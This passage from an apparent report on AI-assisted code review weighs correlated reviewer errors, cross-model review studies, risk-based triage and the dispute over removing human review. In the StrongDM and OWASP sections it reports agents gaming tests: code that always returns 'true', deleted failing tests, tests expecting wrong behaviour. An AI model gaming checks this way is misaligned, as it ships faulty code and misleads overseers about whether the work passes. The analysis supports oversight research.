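The risk is correlated errors, where the author and the reviewer tend to go wrong in the same places. For example, a second copy of the agent that refused back-to-back bookings may make the same mistake about overlaps and approve the rule.

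Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if they all miss the same things. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 of 100 defects. If their errors are independent, about 16 defects will get past both (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If they miss exactly the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing and all 40 get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are closer to the second case, especially when the reviewer has only the code to go by. A written specification gives the reviewer something to check the code against. For example, if the specification allows back-to-back meetings but the code rejects them, even a reviewer that wrongly believes they should be rejected might notice the conflict.

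*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites some evidence that models prefer their own answers. This bias is usually harmless because the models that judge best also write the best answers, but it does harm when their answers are wrong.

Using a different model as the reviewer has limited benefit because different models also share mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

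Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Only a third of the material was code, and some of the records of Claude's reviews were incomplete.

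Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every pairing of two models on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but couldn't run it. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex with GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
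| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Self-review can help, as Codex improved its own work considerably. Claude's self-review had no net benefit, because it repaired three faulty solutions but broke three correct ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it repaired three solutions and broke 13. Review by a different model can therefore make code worse if the reviewer is weaker than the author and free to rewrite the code. A reviewer that can only comment is safer, since a developer or a test can still reject its advice.

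### Reading only the risky changes

Teams can also save people's attention by having them read some changes closely and others hardly at all, but it is hard to choose which. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether review effort can be predicted from information available when an agent opens a pull request, such as the number of lines and the types of file it changes. The study used 33,707 pull requests from the AIDev dataset and defined "high effort" as the fifth with the most reviews and comments.

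The model scored a high-effort pull request above an ordinary one 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96) on pull requests newer than its training data, and 83% of the time on projects it hadn't seen before. Ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time on newer pull requests but only 65% of the time on new projects, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. What counts as a large change evidently varies between projects, so one team's line limit may not suit another.

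If people read only the 20% of pull requests with the highest scores, they would read 69% of the high-effort ones. If 200 out of 1,000 pull requests were high-effort, they would read 138 of those 200 and miss 62.

But a change that takes little effort to review can still be risky. A faulty change approved without comment counts as low effort, so the model learns to mark similar changes as safe to skip. The one-line change to the payment time limit would probably get a low score. The model also sends people mainly to large changes, where they probably miss a larger share of mistakes. Reviewing those changes may still be the best use of their time, but they should expect to read slowly.

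A team can reduce this problem by naming owners for critical code. GitHub lets a project list files that nobody can change without approval from a particular person or group. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends such rules for sensitive files, including deployment scripts and the standing instructions that agents follow. In Kerner's article, CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, adds payments, permissions and database structure to this list.

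With this rule, the change to the payment limit would go to someone who might know how long banks take. The rule doesn't help when the danger is in a file that nobody thought to list. For example, a change to shared code for handling time zones could also release rooms too early.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests deciding how closely to review a change by asking how much damage it could do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that one person will delete next week needs very little review, even if it has 5,000 lines. These questions are a better guide to how much review a change needs than its line count, but someone who knows the system has to answer them.

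Random sampling can show whether the changes that nobody reads are as safe as the team believes, but it won't catch most of the faults. Suppose 800 changes a month go unread and 16 of them (2%) contain a serious fault. If somebody carefully reads 40 at random, there is about a 45% chance of finding none of the 16. Samples become more informative as they add up over time. If the team has read 300 randomly chosen changes without finding a fault, the true rate is very probably below 1%. This assumes that the reader would notice a fault, so the sample deserves much more care than an ordinary review.

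### The dispute over removing human review

The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, works under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the company's technology chief explains that models became good enough in late 2024 for long runs to improve software instead of gradually ruining it. The team still found that agents cheated on tests, for instance by writing code that always returned "true". It therefore writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, often stores them outside the code, and has an AI model estimate how often the software would satisfy them. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

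This is a serious replacement for reading the code, and the scenarios are harder to cheat on than ordinary tests. But they can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the code. For example, testing against a copy of a payment service that always responds instantly won't reveal what happens when a real bank is slow. McCarthy gives no figures for defects. To show that this approach can replace human review, StrongDM would need to report how many serious faults reach its customers and show that similar software with human review has at least as many.

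*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues more generally against mandatory human review. Monperrus argues that people are poor at finding deep errors in plausible code, can't keep up with agents, and end up approving changes as a formality, while AI reviewers are faster and don't get tired. Monperrus acknowledges that an author and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code where the law requires a responsible person.

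The criticism of human review is well supported, but the claim that agents already do at least as well is much weaker. Monperrus bases it partly on agents solving over 80% of SWE-bench tasks. Shen and colleagues found that stronger tests reject 18.6% of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified, though some of the stronger tests are too strict. Monperrus would need to show that AI reviewers catch at least as many defects as people do in the same changes, including the kinds of defects that the code's authors tend to introduce.

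OWASP, by contrast, wants a named person to review, understand and approve every AI-generated change, and doesn't accept an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute. One reason is that agents sometimes delete failing tests or write tests that expect the wrong behaviour. Another is that an AI tool can't accept responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a similar concern about StrongDM's rule and argues that existing regulation isn't prepared for it.

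Debian, a volunteer project that makes a widely used operating system, voted on eight proposals about AI in August 2026. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor bans AI tools, but expects contributors to understand, review and test what the tools produce. Contributors do this review themselves, and the resolution doesn't ask for a second reviewer, which makes the requirement weaker. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that careful review is one of the first things to disappear as the volume of code grows.

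Requiring review doesn't ensure that people read the code or that their reading finds defects the automatic checks miss, so supporters of mandatory review would need to show both. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58% said they understand a change's intent without understanding every detail. Amplifying, which tracks agents' work on GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests in larger public projects in July and August 2026. Responsibility is a separate argument for mandatory review, because a company may want a named person to answer for a change even if that person's review rarely finds anything.

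Others want people to concentrate on intent and design. LeadDev describes developers as moving from reading lines of code to validating what the software is meant to do. People on Anthropic's Claude Code team used to review everything. According to Fung in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Claude now handles style, bugs and tests, while people review what needs their expertise, such as security boundaries, legal risk and whether a feature makes sense for users.

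This is probably the most sensible way to divide the work, since a person is more likely than a model to know what the company wants. But its supporters would need to show that AI reviewers catch the small mistakes nobody else will look for, and that people can recognise a bad design without reading much of the code. Fung suggests tracking how quickly changes go through and how many of them Claude helped to write, but neither number measures missed defects.

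A large company could test much of this on its own low-risk changes. It could have people review a randomly chosen half, send the rest through AI review alone, and count the faults that turn up in each group over the next six months. It would also need to plant some harmless defects, because the worst silent defects might not turn up in time to be counted.
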